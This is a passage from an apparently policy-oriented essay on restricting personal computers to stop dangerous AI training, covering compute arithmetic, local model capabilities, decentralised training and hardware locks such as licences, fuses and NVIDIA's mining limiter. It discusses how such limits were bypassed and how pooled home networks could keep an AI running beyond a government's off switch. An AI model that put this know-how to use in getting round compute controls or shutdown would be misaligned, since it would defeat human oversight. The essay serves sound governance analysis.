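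**Repairs** would become harder because a lock that the computer's owner must not be able to remove has to treat any new part or altered software as a possible attack. The GNU Project's *Opposing Digital Rights Mismanagement* gives the early example of the TiVo, a television recorder that would not run if its owners changed its software, even though they had the legal right to do so. Bode (2026) reports in *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* that only eight US states have passed right-to-repair laws and that nobody enforces them. A lock designed for AI safety would give manufacturers a respectable reason to refuse to allow repairs.

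The best reply to these objections is that the costs are small compared with the danger. A charge of $100 on each of the 255 million PCs that IDC expects manufacturers to ship in 2026 would total about $25 billion, or roughly $3 for each person in the world. Anyone who thought the lock would noticeably reduce the risk of extinction should be glad to pay that. Governments could also subsidise cheap computers and license independent researchers and repairers. But a price increase that hardly matters to most buyers can leave others unable to afford a computer at all, and the money would be wasted if the lock didn't work.

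### Are AI chips like prescription drugs?

In his July 2026 defence of Plan A, Alexander separates two kinds of harm that a regulation can do. It can deprive people of something they want, and its enforcement can give the government new powers or drive people to evade the rule in dangerous ways. The ban on cocaine does both, because people who enjoy cocaine can't legally get it, and enforcing the ban has led to unannounced police raids and violent drug cartels.

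Alexander thinks rules on AI chips would be more like the rules on medicines such as Xanax. Besides the registration and inspections, pharmacies have to prove that thieves can't easily get in, and they record each sale in a database that doctors can read. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the system extremely annoying because he has to deal with forms, patients who miss prescriptions when something goes wrong, and sometimes severe shortages. But he does not think it has turned America into a surveillance state. He expects AI chips to be easier to regulate than Xanax because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories.

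Alexander adds that the US government already imposed comparable rules in January 2026, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must check who their customers are and get an outside laboratory to confirm how powerful the chips are. He had not heard any critic of Plan A complain about this. This may only mean that few people noticed, but it suggests that such rules need not disrupt ordinary life.

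He accepts that Plan A would have real drawbacks. AI chips would become more expensive, the government might temporarily tax consumer hardware, and companies would stop training new open-weight models. Some people want clearer evidence of danger first. He replies that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan until the danger is much more obvious.

For AI chips, this answers most of the objections about privacy at home and the burden on users. Inspectors would visit factories and data centres, and hardly anyone would have to change how they use a laptop. It also partly answers Togelius, because the rules would apply to AI chips whatever method people ran on them. It does much less to answer Schneider-Joseph, because the governments in Plan A would eventually control something that the whole economy runs on, which pharmacy regulators do not.

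The drug comparison is an argument against regulating personal computers. The rules that Alexander considers tolerable mostly affect factories and pharmacies. The police raids came from trying to control what people keep in their homes, where they also keep their computers. A government that only required manufacturers to install a lock might avoid raids at first, but it would have to decide what to do about people who removed the lock or kept an older machine.

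Doctorow's objection also applies if governments require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. A manufacturer could make the chip slow at the arithmetic used in training, but graphics use much of the same arithmetic, so this would spoil many games. It could instead add a mechanism meant to recognise training and stop it. A tax on consumer hardware would make computers more expensive, but they would still run any program their owners chose. Alexander expects manufacturers to redesign their chips so that buyers can avoid the tax, but people who care most about controlling their own computers might prefer to pay it.

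Stopping the release of new open-weight models would affect these people even if nobody restricted their computers. To use a newer model than the ones they had already downloaded, they would have to send their questions to a company's data centre.

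## How much AI work personal computers can do, alone and together

A good home computer can now run capable AI models, so people can use them without sending their questions to a data centre. Training a model takes much more computation than running one, so a limit strict enough to prevent training may hardly affect people who only run models.

A GPU that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations a second, does about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. That speed is about a quarter of the rated speed of NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card, and a reasonable rate to expect on a long training job. The GPU would need about 3 years for a training run of 10^22 FLOP, 317 years for 10^24, and 32,000 years for 10^26, the size at which California's AI safety law starts to apply.

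### Why running a model takes so little

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, or two operations per weight. A model with 27 billion weights therefore needs about 5.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, and the GPU can do enough arithmetic for about 1,850 tokens a second.

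Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for running a model, but the main difference is the number of tokens. A chatbot's answer might be 400 tokens long. A well-known 2022 study recommended training on roughly 20 tokens per weight. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers of recent open-weight models use about 20 times as many, or about 400 per weight. For a model with 27 billion weights, this comes to 11 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The GPU can run a model of this size but would need about 550 years to train it.

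The table shows how long the arithmetic alone would take on three machines. The slowest is roughly the 10 megahertz computer that Berglas proposed, if it completes one operation per clock tick.

| Job | FLOP | At 10^14 FLOP/s | At 10^12 FLOP/s | At 10^7 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token from a 27-billion-weight model | 5.4 × 10^10 | 0.0005 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 90 minutes |
| An answer of 400 tokens | 2.2 × 10^13 | 0.2 seconds | 22 seconds | 25 days |
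| Further training of the model on 10 million tokens | 1.6 × 10^18 | 4.5 hours | 19 days | 5,100 years |
| A training run of 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 | 3 years | 317 years | 32 million years |
| A training run of 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 317 years | 32,000 years | 3 billion years |

As a speed limit gets stricter, it blocks training long before it blocks inference. At 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the GPU's speed, nobody could finish even the smaller training run in a lifetime, but a short answer would still arrive in less than half a minute. A patient attacker might wait overnight. To make a short answer take longer than that, a government would have to limit computers to less than about 10^9 FLOP/s, a speed ordinary PCs passed around 2000.

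Modern models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so they use many more tokens than their answers contain. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, describes running a 27-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on a high-end laptop and a small desktop. He asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. On its highest setting, the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and then 3,223 tokens of drawing, which took 21 minutes. With reasoning turned off, it took just over two minutes and drew a worse picture.

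He was getting about 20 tokens a second, roughly 1% of what the arithmetic in the table would allow on a GPU. A machine limited to 10^12 FLOP/s can do enough arithmetic for 18 or 19 tokens a second. So a speed limit that made training a hundred times slower could have left his model's output speed almost unchanged.

### Memory matters more

The reason is that, for every token, a computer has to read the weights from memory before it can multiply them. Willison's compressed copy of the model is a 17-gigabyte file. NVIDIA rates the memory of his desktop, a DGX Spark, at 273 gigabytes per second, so the machine can read the file about 16 times a second, producing one token each time, which leaves most of its capacity for arithmetic idle.

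A computer can use that idle capacity by answering many questions at once, because it then reads each weight only once for all of them. With enough memory to keep track of them, the GPU in the table could run about 90 conversations at 20 tokens a second each, while a machine limited to 10^12 FLOP/s could run one. Reading long documents also takes a lot of arithmetic, because the computer can process the text in large batches. The GPU would take about a minute to read 100,000 tokens of program code, and the slower machine would take an hour and a half. A moderate speed limit would therefore hinder someone running many AI agents at once at home, but not someone who wants one good answer.

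A memory limit restricts inference more directly. If the 17-gigabyte file doesn't fit in a computer's memory, the owner can leave the weights on disk, but then the computer has to read the whole file for every token. A good solid-state drive reads about 5 gigabytes a second, so each token would take 3.4 seconds, a short answer would take 23 minutes and the pelican would take a day. An old hard disk would be about 25 times slower. To make running a large model impossible rather than just slow, a government would have to limit storage too, as Cogliati wanted.

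Newer designs have made memory even more important relative to speed, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. The Chinese company Moonshot released one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the autumn of 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore needs about a hundred times as much memory as the 27-billion-weight model but only four times as much arithmetic per token.

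Even with its weights compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 44 top gaming cards. It would just fit on three of Apple's largest Mac Studios, which together exceed the memory part of the MIRI draft's 16-H100 threshold. For now, memory is expensive enough to keep the best open-weight models out of nearly every home without any regulation.

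Training needs more memory than inference does. Standard methods keep about 16 bytes for each weight during training, to record the weight itself, how to adjust it and how it has been changing. A 32-gigabyte gaming card can therefore train a model of about 2 billion weights, while a 27-billion-weight model would need over 400 gigabytes. Adjusting an existing model is much easier. Hobbyists usually leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which is how the further training listed in the table could be done in an evening on a single card.

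### What home computers can run now

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a model running on a gaming card could match the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still the most careful measurement of models that run at home. Epoch AI's data also show how quickly these models improved on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Mistral 7B scored 18% in October 2023, below the 25% expected from guessing. In July 2025, a model from LG with 32 billion weights scored 74%, close to the 75% scored by OpenAI's o1, which was one of the best models in the world when it came out seven months earlier.

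Later evidence is consistent with a lag of about a year or less. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, compared small open-weight models with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' general index, the same as GPT-5 on its medium setting. The leading closed models had reached 57 by then. With compression, Qwen3.5 27B can run on a MacBook.

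Alibaba's August 2026 model, Qwen 3.8 27B, has 27 billion weights and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Willison thought it would have been competitive with the best closed models of a year before. It could also work as a coding agent, reading through files, writing a program and testing it without help at each step.

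These comparisons probably make small models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. If small models have the same problem, Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months would become roughly 10 to 16.

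PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of it. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the August model a score of 20. This score is not comparable with the earlier 52 because the new index contains different tests, at least one of them a deliberately hard selection. The median for similar models is 11, so Alibaba's model seems good for its size. It is also slow. Artificial Analysis found that it took 29 minutes per task at 64 tokens a second. At the speed Willison got at home, the same task would take about an hour and a half.

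Small models are also worse than large ones at remembering facts, and their memory will probably improve more slowly than their reasoning. On a test that rewards correct answers and penalises made-up ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, even though the two had equal scores overall. Artificial Analysis attributes this gap to size, since a model with fewer weights has less room for facts, and says that extra reasoning cannot make up the difference. Someone planning an attack might find that a small model reasons well but gets important details wrong. However, a model on a home computer can also search the internet or a folder of documents, which partly makes up for its poor memory.

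The evidence suggests that a gaming PC or an expensive laptop can do roughly what the best AI in the world could do about a year ago, though more slowly and with more mistakes. A dangerous ability that appears in a leading company's model could therefore reach home computers about a year later, if somebody keeps releasing open-weight models. A limit on personal computers would have to be working by then to prevent people from misusing that ability.

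### The best open-weight models and the people misusing them

Open-weight models that are too big for a gaming card are much closer to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models that reached these scores earlier, which would make the true gap wider.

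The lag is longer in hacking, where misuse is easiest to observe. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind closed models on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier evaluations. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months, which would place the best open-weight model roughly level with the closed models of March or April 2026. In April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag holds, open-weight models would reach that level at about the end of 2026.

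Attackers are already using open-weight models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It largely blamed widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to other companies' models without permission. It said the attackers were not exploiting any new kind of weakness.

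This is good evidence that people misuse open-weight models, but much weaker evidence for limiting personal computers. The agency did not say where the models were running. An attacker can rent a server for a few dollars an hour, and the strongest models don't fit on a home machine, so renting makes more sense for them. GLM-5.2, the model AISI tested, has 753 billion weights and takes up about 380 gigabytes when compressed. Somebody who buys illegal access to a closed model needs only a computer that can send and receive text. A limit on home machines would not affect these attackers unless governments also regulated the companies that rent out servers, which are easier to find than the attackers.

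A limit on home computers would matter more if governments regulated servers, because home computers would then be the obvious way to avoid those rules. A home computer could still do a lot of damage in a month. At 20 tokens a second, Willison's laptop would produce about 52 million tokens in that time, or nearly 40 million words.

### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

The models that fit under a fixed memory cap improve from year to year. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open-weight models that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run in May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop had 128 gigabytes of memory on both dates, but the best model's score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 to 47. This is a large improvement, but the article reads too much into the index when it calls the change a 4.7-fold increase in intelligence and compares it with Moore's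 law. A score of 40 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 20.

*Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) cites Alibaba's report that its new 56-gigabyte model was better at coding than its previous flagship, which took up 807 gigabytes. A memory limit set to exclude the old flagship would have allowed the new model.

Some of this progress comes from letting models reason for longer, which takes more time rather than more memory, but the share seems modest. Google's Gemma 3 scored 10 at its release in March 2025, and a year later a version of Gemma 4 that still fits on a laptop scored 39. Gemma 4 scored 32 with reasoning turned off, so reasoning accounts for only 7 points of the 29-point gain.

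Developers also train small models on much more data than they used to. Epoch AI found that training data per weight in open-weight models has tripled each year since 2022. Companies spend more on training to make a model that costs less to run. This undermines a memory limit, because the finished model is small, but it doesn't make training on home computers any more feasible.

Programmers keep finding ways to make existing models faster too. Alibaba's August model includes a small extra component that guesses several tokens ahead. The main model can check all the guesses in one pass through its weights, so it produces more than one token per pass. Two days after the release, Willison tried new software that used this feature and found the model ran about 72% faster on the same machine.

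For training, the important number is how quickly algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite is a long-run average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. A training job of 10^26 FLOP would take the GPU about 32,000 years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same GPU could match the result with one year of computing after about 5.8 years of progress, or after 9.4 years at the threefold rate. For a job of 10^24 FLOP, the wait would be 3.2 years at the sixfold rate and 5.2 at the threefold rate.

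A speed limit also delays home training less at the faster rate of sixfold a year. Making every computer ten times slower would delay it by 1.3 years, and making every computer a thousand times slower would delay it by less than four. These delays are short compared with the time a government would need to agree on a limit and bring it into force.

A serious objection to this calculation is that many improvements in algorithms give their full benefit only in very large training runs. Suppose a new method needs a tenth as much computation as the old one in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but a thousandth as much in a run of 10^26. Researchers who study leading models will measure a thousandfold gain, but somebody training at home will get only a tenfold one. The transformer is the usual example, because its advantage over older networks grew as training runs got bigger.

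If this is right, the trend should slow as a job shrinks towards the size that a home computer can handle, because the gains that depend on scale disappear. It is hard to say by how much. If home training got only half of the sixfold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, its yearly gain would be the square root of six, or about 2.4 times. It would then take nearly 12 years, instead of 5.8, for the job of 10^26 FLOP to fit on one GPU.

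The rapid improvement of small models is evidence that big companies can fit more ability into a laptop, but it is weak evidence of what someone with only a laptop could create. Companies made these models with enormous training runs, often using the output of even larger models as training data. However, people at home can download these models and train them further, and so benefit from work that was possible only at large scale.

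The price of using models has also been falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. This drop reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms. The rate is still a useful guide for setting a limit meant to stop people from running dangerous models, since the same pressures are making models easier to run everywhere.

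### Pooling computers

If one GPU needs 317 years for a job of 10^24 FLOP, then 317 GPUs would need one year, assuming they worked together perfectly. The job of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 GPUs in the same time. Gamers own many millions of them, so the obstacle is getting the GPUs to work together.

The most common way to share a training job is to give each machine its own copy of the model and a different part of the data. The machines then have to combine what they have learned, or their copies will diverge. For a model of 10 billion weights at two bytes each, they must exchange about 20 gigabytes. Chips in a data centre do this almost instantly, over connections thousands of times faster than a household's. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than two hours, and a large training run requires many thousands of these exchanges.

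This used to make the idea hopeless, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that reduce the communication, often by a factor of up to 500. At that rate, the two hours become 16 seconds. The paper recommends distinguishing distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, a single company trains a model across several of its own data centres. Leading companies already do this because no single site can supply enough electricity. In decentralised training, many volunteers contribute hardware over the internet and nobody is fully in charge.

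Decentralised training projects exist but are small. By July 2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion weights on GPUs on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models performed worse than others of the same size, though Kryś and colleagues note that the developers were mainly trying to prove that the approach worked. A year later, Astral Codex Ten put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. If a leading model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, that run took 10^23 FLOP, which would take the GPU in the table 32 years. The run used AI chips in several places rather than home computers.

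People have pooled home computers on a much larger scale for other purposes. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak, and was the first computing project of any kind to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. If a pool like that could train an AI at a tenth of its full speed, it would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months and one of 10^26 FLOP in 32 years. Kryś and colleagues warn against taking such comparisons literally. Folding@home could split its work into parts that volunteers' machines completed separately, while the machines in a training run depend on each other's results.

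The AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A is that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. This is more pessimistic about pooling than the Folding@home figures might suggest. If phones last about four years and PCs about five, the 2025 rate of sales implies that about 6.5 billion of these devices are in use, 5% of which is about 330 million. If each could sustain 10^12 FLOP/s, which is generous for a phone, they could in theory complete 10^26 FLOP in less than four days. Plan A must therefore assume that pooling wastes nearly all of the devices' computing power, that training leading models will take far more than 10^26 FLOP, or some of both.

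It is fair to assume that pooling phones would waste much of their computing power, because they have little memory, slow connections and owners who want to use them. But the estimate depends on how wasteful pooling is, and researchers are working to reduce the waste. If it fell by a factor of ten, half a percent of the world's devices would be enough. That is still over 30 million, and nobody could organise that many volunteers in secret. A few hundred thousand of the best gaming PCs would have as much raw speed as tens of millions of phones, so a pool of those PCs is a more plausible threat than a pool of all kinds of devices.

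The obstacles are smaller for hardware that companies buy for AI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, found that a well-funded developer could exceed the training limits in existing and proposed rules by spreading out its hardware, and that regulators would need additional measures to detect this.

Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to keep their lead. Methods that reduce communication between machines don't reduce the amount of computation, and any method that helps volunteers will also help a company with a hundred thousand AI chips. Volunteers have a better chance of competing at the later stages of training, when a developer improves an existing model's reasoning or teaches it a skill, because those stages require less communication. Volunteers who pool their home computers are therefore more likely to improve a large company's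 open-weight model than to make a leading model from scratch.

Capping each computer's speed would make pooling much harder. At 10^12 FLOP/s, a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 32,000 perfectly coordinated computers instead of 317, and coordination gets less efficient as the number of machines grows. A memory cap would make pooling harder still, because each computer could hold only a small piece of the model and would constantly have to send intermediate results to the others.

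Pooling personal computers could also make an AI harder to turn off. Running a large open-weight model for thousands of users today requires specialised chips in a data centre, which a government can order the owner to shut down. Kryś and colleagues describe a possible network in which home machines find each other, share the work and replace any member that drops out. No project had fully built one when they wrote, but several were trying, and participants acknowledged that they had no clear solution to the lack of an off switch. To shut down such a network, a government would have to disconnect its members one household at a time.

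## Can a chip hold a limit against its owner?

If every computer came with a built-in limit that its owner could not remove, a government would have less need to disconnect households one at a time. A manufacturer has five main ways to build one in. From hardest to easiest to undo, it can leave out the faster circuits, permanently disable some of them, restrict the links between chips, make the chip require a licence that expires, or add software that detects and slows forbidden jobs. The limits that are hardest to undo are also the worst at distinguishing AI from other computing.

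### Leaving out circuits or disabling them

The most secure way to limit a chip is to leave circuits out of it, because nobody can add transistors at home. Memory can be limited in the same way. A processor selects a place in memory by sending a number along a set of wires, and with *n* wires it can reach 2^*n* places. The first IBM PC had 20 of these wires and could reach 1,048,576 bytes, about as much memory as Berglas wanted to allow. An owner could not improve the chip, but could still buy a second computer or use a disk as slow extra memory.

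This kind of limit slows down nearly everything, though a manufacturer can target AI to some extent. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has special circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in AI. The card is rated at 419 trillion operations a second with these circuits, while its ordinary graphics circuits perform about 105 trillion. Disabling the special circuits would make AI run about four times slower and leave traditional graphics as fast as before, but many recent games use those circuits to sharpen the picture. If algorithms keep improving three- to sixfold a year, a fourfold cut would delay home training by only 9 to 15 months.

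Limiting a chip's internal memory can slow some tasks much more than others, according to simulations of an NVIDIA AI chip in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026). With an eighth of its usual cache (a small, fast memory on the chip), the simulated chip read a user's question up to 80% more slowly but wrote the answer about as fast as before. When the cache took eight times as long to respond, writing slowed by 80% and reading hardly changed. Reducing the chip's clock speeds was less selective and affected all kinds of work.

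The circuits that Ma and Forzani propose would stay inactive until somebody triggered them, perhaps because an AI was misbehaving. Ma and Forzani assume that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the chip. That is reasonable for an AI that has spread to somebody's computer as a worm, but it doesn't show that the chip would hold a limit against a hostile owner, because it takes for granted that the owner can't alter the chip.

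Manufacturers also make fast circuits and then disable them, for example by burning out microscopic fuses at the factory. NVIDIA uses one chip design in both its RTX 4090 gaming card and a workstation card that cost about four times as much at launch. AI training relies heavily on arithmetic that multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps a more precise running total. NVIDIA rates the workstation card at 364 trillion of these operations a second and the gaming card at 165 trillion. So NVIDIA already sells a consumer card that is slower at AI training than its chip design allows, with little effect on games. No owner appears to have publicly restored the missing speed.

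This only works if the maker permanently disables the circuits. In 2009, buyers of some AMD processors found that they could turn on cores that AMD had disabled.

The industry analyst Nathan Brookwood doubted that companies competing to build the fastest chips would agree to slow them down, according to Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024). NVIDIA's gaming cards suggest that companies will do so when slowing a chip protects a more expensive product, but a government would have to give them another reason.

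### Restricting the links between chips

A limit on the links between chips leaves each chip at full speed but restricts how many can work together. The research organisation RAND proposed one in a January 2024 working paper on ways to limit what American chips can do. The paper's abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Under this "fixed set" scheme, a chip would exchange data quickly with a group of chips authorised in advance, and slowly with all others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar proposal with a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the group.

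The restriction distinguishes large clusters from small ones, so it should not affect someone with a single gaming card. But a gaming card exchanges data with other cards through the same socket that connects it to the rest of the PC, at up to 64 gigabytes per second. If that socket were limited to 1 gigabyte per second, a game would take 32 seconds to fill the card's memory instead of half a second. The card would therefore have to detect what it was connected to. Universities and film studios would need authorisation whenever they rearranged their machines.

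A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would also not stop volunteers from pooling their computers over the internet, because a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second is 400 times slower than the limit. Ansari considers link limits inside the chip speculative and found no published analysis of what limit would prevent the largest training runs while allowing other scientific computing.

### Licences that run out

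*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple design for a licence. A regulator sends the owner a small signed file that allows one named chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is for that chip and has not been used before, and counts down as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

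A chip like this cannot detect what it is computing, so an hour of gaming uses up the same amount of the licence as an hour of training. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a gaming card just under five days of continuous use at 2.4 billion cycles a second.

Petrie designed the scheme for AI chips, and it would work badly on home PCs. A chip loses the rest of its licence when someone turns it off, and its secure memory may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. A PC turned off every night would use up a hundred licences in little more than three months. Petrie suggests that a chip without suitable memory could instead request permission each time it starts, but then every PC would need a way to reach the regulator before it could do anything.

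Sending a stop signal to a computer that somebody is misusing is an unreliable way to shut it down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the owner controls which messages reach the chip and can block the signal. A regulator can turn off an uncooperative owner's machine only if the machine needs regular permission to stay on, so everyone else's machine needs permission too. This is much less convenient than letting computers run freely and stopping only the few that are misused.

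Ansari reports that under RAND's gentler version, a chip would slow to 1% of its speed when its licence expired. This resembles Intel On Demand, which unlocks features in server processors when the customer pays for them. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same choice between shutting a chip down and slowing it. However, a good gaming card at 1% of its speed can still run a downloaded model, so an expired licence would stop serious training on it but not misuse.

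Petrie later proposed a version that would be harder to remove. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, each of which separately checks for a licence and blocks an essential function if there isn't one. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most half a percent of those in an H100. The circuits would not help if someone stole the regulator's private key and issued false licences, a risk that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also raises. To prevent this, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

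### NVIDIA's attempt to recognise cryptocurrency mining

To slow AI training without slowing games, a chip has to detect what its owner is doing. This is possible when nobody is trying to hide it. Ansari cites programs that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and memory traffic, but nobody had systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Honest users would also notice the mistakes. If a detector misjudged 5% of games, someone who played one game a day would have one slowed down about every three weeks.

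The closest real test on home computers was a limit on cryptocurrency mining, not AI. In early 2021, people could earn Ethereum by mining, which meant doing a particular calculation over and over. Gaming graphics cards were good at it, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA wanted to keep its cards for gamers and sell miners a separate product, so it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and do it at about half speed, while running games normally. The driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the firmware (the built-in software that starts the card) all checked one another, so the limit did not depend on the driver alone.

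Less than three weeks after the card went on sale in late February, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver for software developers that removed the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

In May 2021, NVIDIA began selling new versions of several cards with a revised limiter on Ethereum mining. Miners were getting about 70% of full speed by August and full speed by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so NVIDIA no longer had a reason to keep the limit.

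A partial limit may have been good enough for NVIDIA's purpose. Miners wanted profit, so a card that earned 30% less was less attractive even if they could still use it. But gaming cards kept selling for well above list price throughout 2021, so the limiter did not end the shortage. A limit on dangerous AI would have to do much more, because halving a home computer's speed would delay a dangerous training run by only a few months, even if no one removed the limit.

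Ethereum mining was also easier for NVIDIA to detect than AI training would be. Every miner had to do the same calculation, because the network rejected anything else, while people who train AI can use different methods. Petrie thinks his licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it would not have to distinguish one job from another.

On the other hand, the limiter was a quick commercial project, and NVIDIA lost little when it failed. A company that faced heavy penalties would test its drivers more carefully and might spend years on the design. The accident with the driver would still be a serious warning for a government, because one mistake by the manufacturer removed the limit for owners without any skill on their part. If the same thing happened with an AI limit, nobody could make owners give back the driver.

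### Banknotes and game consoles

Detection has worked better for banknotes. Many colour copiers will not copy them, and in 2003 Adobe built a detector supplied by a group of central banks into its image editor, Photoshop. The companies did this voluntarily. The detection is a small nuisance for designers and teachers with a lawful reason to reproduce a banknote, and almost nobody else notices it.

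Central banks have an unusual advantage in preventing the copying of banknotes because they design both the detector and the thing it has to find. Many notes carry a pattern of small rings that copiers can recognise and that rarely occurs by chance. A person who writes an AI training program has no reason to include a mark that identifies it. Banknote detection also doesn't have to be perfect. Counterfeiters still print fake notes on ordinary printers, but the detector is useful if it discourages most of the people who would otherwise have tried the office copier. A limit on AI training can tolerate fewer failures, because one person who trains a dangerous AI could do far more damage than one counterfeiter.

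Game consoles are a better guide to how long a lock can hold against its owner. Their makers allow only signed code, mainly to prevent piracy, and each company controls the whole design of the machine. The results vary widely:

| Console | On sale from | How long its protections held |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | About four years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | About a year |
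| Xbox One | November 2013 | More than ten years |

The Nintendo Switch had a flaw in a part of its chip that software updates, the usual remedy for a broken lock, could not change. Nintendo fixed the flaw in later consoles, but by the end of 2017 it had already sold nearly 15 million with the flaw.

The Xbox One shows that a company can build a cheap consumer device that resists its owner for a long time. Tony Chen, an engineer who worked on its security, said in a 2019 talk that Microsoft wanted an attack to cost at least as much as ten games, or about $600. That goal is sensible against piracy, since few people will spend $600 to avoid paying $60, but someone who wanted to make a pathogen would probably spend the $600.

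Microsoft also gave hobbyists a way to run their own programs on the Xbox One, for a small fee. Sony had let PlayStation 3 owners install the Linux operating system, but it removed that option in April 2010, and hackers defeated the console's protections before the end of the year. A lock plausibly lasts longer when skilled people who only want to write programs have no reason to attack it, though two consoles are not much evidence. A lock against AI training could not offer the same freedom, because a hobbyist who can run any program can also run a training program.

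Console makers also deter tampering by banning altered consoles from their online services. Many players would rather keep their online games than run pirated ones. Someone who runs a downloaded AI model at home may not need any online service, so the threat of a ban might not deter them.

### A second processor that enforces the rules

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees mentioned earlier are the most ambitious attempt to combine precise rules with strong physical protection. The short memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) calls for AI chips with a second processor that checks every job against rules set by several governments. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently destroying the device. Governments should also be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

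Three longer papers followed in 2025. Petrie and colleagues describe a design in which a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", which can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. Suppose the rules ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Whenever a chip finishes part of a run, its guarantee processor signs a receipt recording how much computation has gone into the result. If three chips contribute 4, 3 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a model, the model carries a receipt for 9 × 10^23. A further job of 2 × 10^23 would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^24, which is over the limit, so the chips would not run it.

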